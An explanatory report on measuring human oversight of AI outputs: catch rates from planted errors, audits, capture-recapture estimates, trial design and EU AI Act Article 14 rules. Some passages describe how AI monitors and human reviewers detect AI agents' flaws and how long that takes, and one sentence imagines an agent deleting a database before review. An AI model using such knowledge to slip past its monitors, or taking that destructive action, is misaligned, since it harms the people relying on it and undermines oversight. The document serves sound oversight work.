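Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for human oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone. A workflow can meet one standard and fail the other, as these invented figures show.

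| | AI alone | Person alone | Together | Better than the AI? | No worse than the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable AI | 96% | 80% | 90% | No | Yes |
| Faulty AI | 50% | 80% | 65% | Yes | No |
| Moderately good AI | 85% | 80% | 90% | Yes | Yes |

Both failures occurred in the heart-sound experiment. While the AI was reliable, the doctors who used it were less accurate than the AI alone, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. Once the AI began to fail, they did better than the AI but worse than doctors who had not yet seen its answer.

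Schlicker and colleagues would count oversight as successful if it met either standard. That seems too lenient, because a workflow that fails the first would be more accurate without the person, and one that fails the second would be more accurate without the AI. An organisation might still accept a small loss of accuracy to save time, but it should do so knowingly.

Suppose physicians review letters drafted by AI. If 1% of the drafts contain an error, and physicians correct 70% of those errors without introducing new ones, 0.3% of the letters go out with an error. This is better than the AI alone, where every draft is sent unread. It is worse than the person alone if physicians make errors in only 0.2% of the letters they write themselves.

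The unaided baseline can also change. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI for other procedures. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort could explain some of the fall. But if reviewers do lose skill, the second standard will become easier to meet even if the workflow hasn't improved. An organisation should therefore measure unaided performance before it introduces the AI system and keep that figure for comparison.

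### Counting planted errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 42 of 60, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 80%. If they catch 48 of 60 the next quarter, the apparent gain of 10 percentage points could easily be luck, since the interval for the difference runs from about 5 points worse to 25 points better. To know the catch rate to within 5 points either way, the organisation would need to plant about 320 errors. Scores for individual reviewers are even less certain, because ten reviewers who share 60 planted errors see only six each.

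The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. Dong and colleagues altered 34 AI scores but excluded eight from the analysis, including those an expert could recognise as wrong only with knowledge from outside the video. This made the test fairer, but recognising real errors may require such knowledge. Lijo also cautions that planted errors can make detection look better than it is.

Where in the workflow the organisation plants the errors also matters. If it puts all 60 in the reviewers' queue, it learns nothing about errors that a filter would have stopped reviewers from seeing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws across all the work of their AI agents and report the share that neither AI monitors nor people identify.

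### Auditing approved outputs

In an audit, an expert re-checks a random sample of approved drafts to find real errors that the review missed. The expert has all the source documents and as much time as the work needs.

Suppose the expert checks k drafts and finds no errors. If the rate of escaped errors were q, the chance of this would be (1 − q)^k, or roughly exp(−qk). This falls to 5% when qk is about 3, so an organisation needs about 3/q clean audits to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below q. That is about 300 audits for a rate of 1%, 600 for 0.5% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

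A good process can easily fail this test. In the example of 1,000 drafts a day, about 0.3% of the approved drafts contain an error. An audit of 300 of those drafts would find at least one error about 59% of the time, even though the true rate is well below 1%.

An audit that finds errors can also provide a rough catch rate. Over 100 days, the reviewer in the example catches 700 errors and approves about 99,300 drafts. If an audit of 1,000 approved drafts finds three errors, the reviewer missed an estimated 298 errors in total, for a catch rate of 70%. But three errors in 1,000 are compatible with a true error rate among approved drafts of 0.06% to 0.87%, so the catch rate could be as low as 45% or as high as 92%. At six minutes per draft, the audit takes 100 hours. Planting errors gives a more precise estimate for less work, but only the audit covers kinds of error that nobody thought to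 plant.

The auditor can miss errors too. Errors are even rarer among approved drafts than among all drafts, so the low-prevalence effect could be stronger for the auditor than for the first reviewer. Knowing that a colleague has approved every draft in the sample could also make the auditor less careful. The organisation could mix in rejected drafts and some with planted errors, without telling the auditor which are which. The share of planted errors the auditor catches then gives some idea of how many real ones the audit missed.

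The EDPS points out that sampling usually finds errors after they have taken effect, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample get no correction. It recommends samples that represent different groups of people, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An organisation that samples risky drafts more heavily must give them less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

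Complaints and later corrections can supplement an audit. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording what kind of review each AI output received, any defects, their severity and how long they went unnoticed. These records are most useful for errors with visible consequences and will miss many others. A fall in complaints may only mean that fewer people noticed the errors.

### Estimating errors that nobody found

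Comparing the errors found by two independent reviewers can give an estimate of the total number of errors, including those that both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

Suppose one reviewer finds seven errors in a batch, the other finds six, and five are the same. The first reviewer found five of the second's six errors, or 83%. If the first reviewer also found 83% of all the errors, the total is

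7 × 6 / 5 = 8.4

The two reviewers found eight different errors between them, so the estimate suggests that they missed fewer than one.

With such small numbers, a slight change in the number of errors in common changes the result considerably. Four errors in common would give 10.5, and six would give 7. The organisation also has to confirm that each reported error is real.

A more serious weakness is that the method cannot detect shared blind spots. In the earlier example, each reviewer missed 30% of the 10 errors, including 15% that neither could see. The expected overlap gives an estimate of 8.5, which leaves out the errors invisible to both. The estimate will also be too low if both reviewers find the same errors difficult, or if one sees the other's comments. If one reviewer concentrates on doses and the other on missing advice, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate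 will be too high.

Planted errors that both reviewers miss can reveal some of their shared blind spots. When the reviewers come from the same profession and use the same sources, it is safest to treat the capture–recapture estimate of the number of errors as a minimum.

### False alarms and reviewer time

A reviewer who flags every draft catches all 60 planted errors, so a test also needs correct drafts to measure false alarms. In an example from Gan and Gan's model, an organisation's automated checker has failed. If its staff accept false alarms on 20% of correct items instead of 5%, they detect 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. Yet d′, which measures their ability to tell faulty items from correct ones, is about 0.86 in both cases. Someone who saw only the catch rates would think that the staff had become much better at checking.

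Time matters for a similar reason, because a workflow may catch more errors only by taking longer. Lijo recommends comparing both the working time and the escaped errors of two workflows. If one is faster but lets more errors through, the break-even cost of an error is

minutes saved per task / extra escaped errors per task

Suppose a new screen saves one minute per draft but lowers the catch rate from 70% to 60%. If 1% of drafts contain an error, reviewers save 1,000 minutes per 1,000 drafts but miss one more error. The new screen is worthwhile only if a missed error takes less than about 17 hours to deal with.

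Lijo applies the formula to an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen because AI handled it badly. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes on average and 70.6% got the right answer, compared with 37.7 minutes and 84.5% for those without it. Using the AI saved time overall only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 49 minutes.

When an AI agent acts before anyone reviews its work, delay matters as well as the time the reviewer spends. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the delay into the time from the action to an AI monitor's warning, from the warning to human review, and from the review to a remedy. A reviewer who needs two minutes to spot a deleted database may still be too late if the warning was in a queue all night.

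### Comparing two workflows

To find out whether a new workflow is better, an organisation should randomly assign reviewers or drafts to the old and new versions. If reviewers could choose, the keenest might try the new version first and make it look better than it is. Alternatively, each reviewer could use both versions, in random order and with different drafts. Differences in skill between groups would then not affect the comparison, but practice with one version may affect how reviewers perform with the other.

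Both workflows need the same mix of errors. Some errors are far harder to catch than others, as the programmers' results showed, so a slightly easier set in one workflow could outweigh any effect of the screen. The simplest safeguard is to use every planted error in both workflows, with different reviewers in each.

Errors should be about as common in the test as they are in normal work, because a safeguard that reduces misses when errors are common may not do so when they are rare. This happened with the stronger warning about marks on mammograms.

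A trial takes a long time if errors are kept about as rare as they are in normal work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%, an organisation needs about 290 errors in each of the two workflows it is comparing. Planting 10 errors a day in its 1,000 daily drafts would raise prevalence only from 1% to 2%, but with those errors divided equally between the workflows, the trial would take 58 working days.

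Sessions should last as long as they do in ordinary work, and planted errors should appear at random points in them. The organisation can then see whether the catch rate falls during a session, and whether the new workflow affects that decline. All reviewers should read the same number of drafts. Otherwise, the data from late in the session will come mostly from fast readers, a problem that complicated the result for Anthropic's testers.

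Lijo advises auditing the finished work from both workflows without telling the auditor which is which. The analysis also has to allow for one careless reviewer missing many errors. In Lijo's simulation with 16 workers, 95% intervals that treated every task as independent contained the true value only 88% of the time. Adding more drafts per reviewer does little to fix this, so a trial needs a reasonable number of reviewers.

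### What EU rules and guidance require

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much.

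The article contains a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a camera in a public place. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so either of them can stop a mistaken match. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

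These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for postponing them. The current dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law.

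Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 14 does not require a measured catch rate, even for pairs of people who confirm biometric matches, or specify how to show that someone is aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist asking, for example, whether staff know about overreliance and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could have staff monitor the system for a set time and record whether the staff detect and correct its errors.

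The checklist is cheaper, but a team could pass it and still miss most errors. The test measures whether reviewers catch errors, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when the checklist result is unclear. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

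The EDPS guidance does not require a measured catch rate either, and it expressly offers no legal interpretation. It recommends regular external audits of how much people depend on a system, whether they have enough time and whether alerts are tiring them. It also suggests second reviewers and planted threats like those used in airport security. It describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux for organisations to publish the results of tests of their human oversight. The guidance concludes that standard measures of oversight performance are urgently needed.

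Even with standard measures, someone would have to decide what catch rate is high enough. At a 2025 seminar summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a working group of legal scholars noted that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement as well as legal criteria. A catch rate of 70% might be acceptable for clumsy greetings in patient letters but not for wrong doses, so an organisation should set separate targets for different kinds of error.
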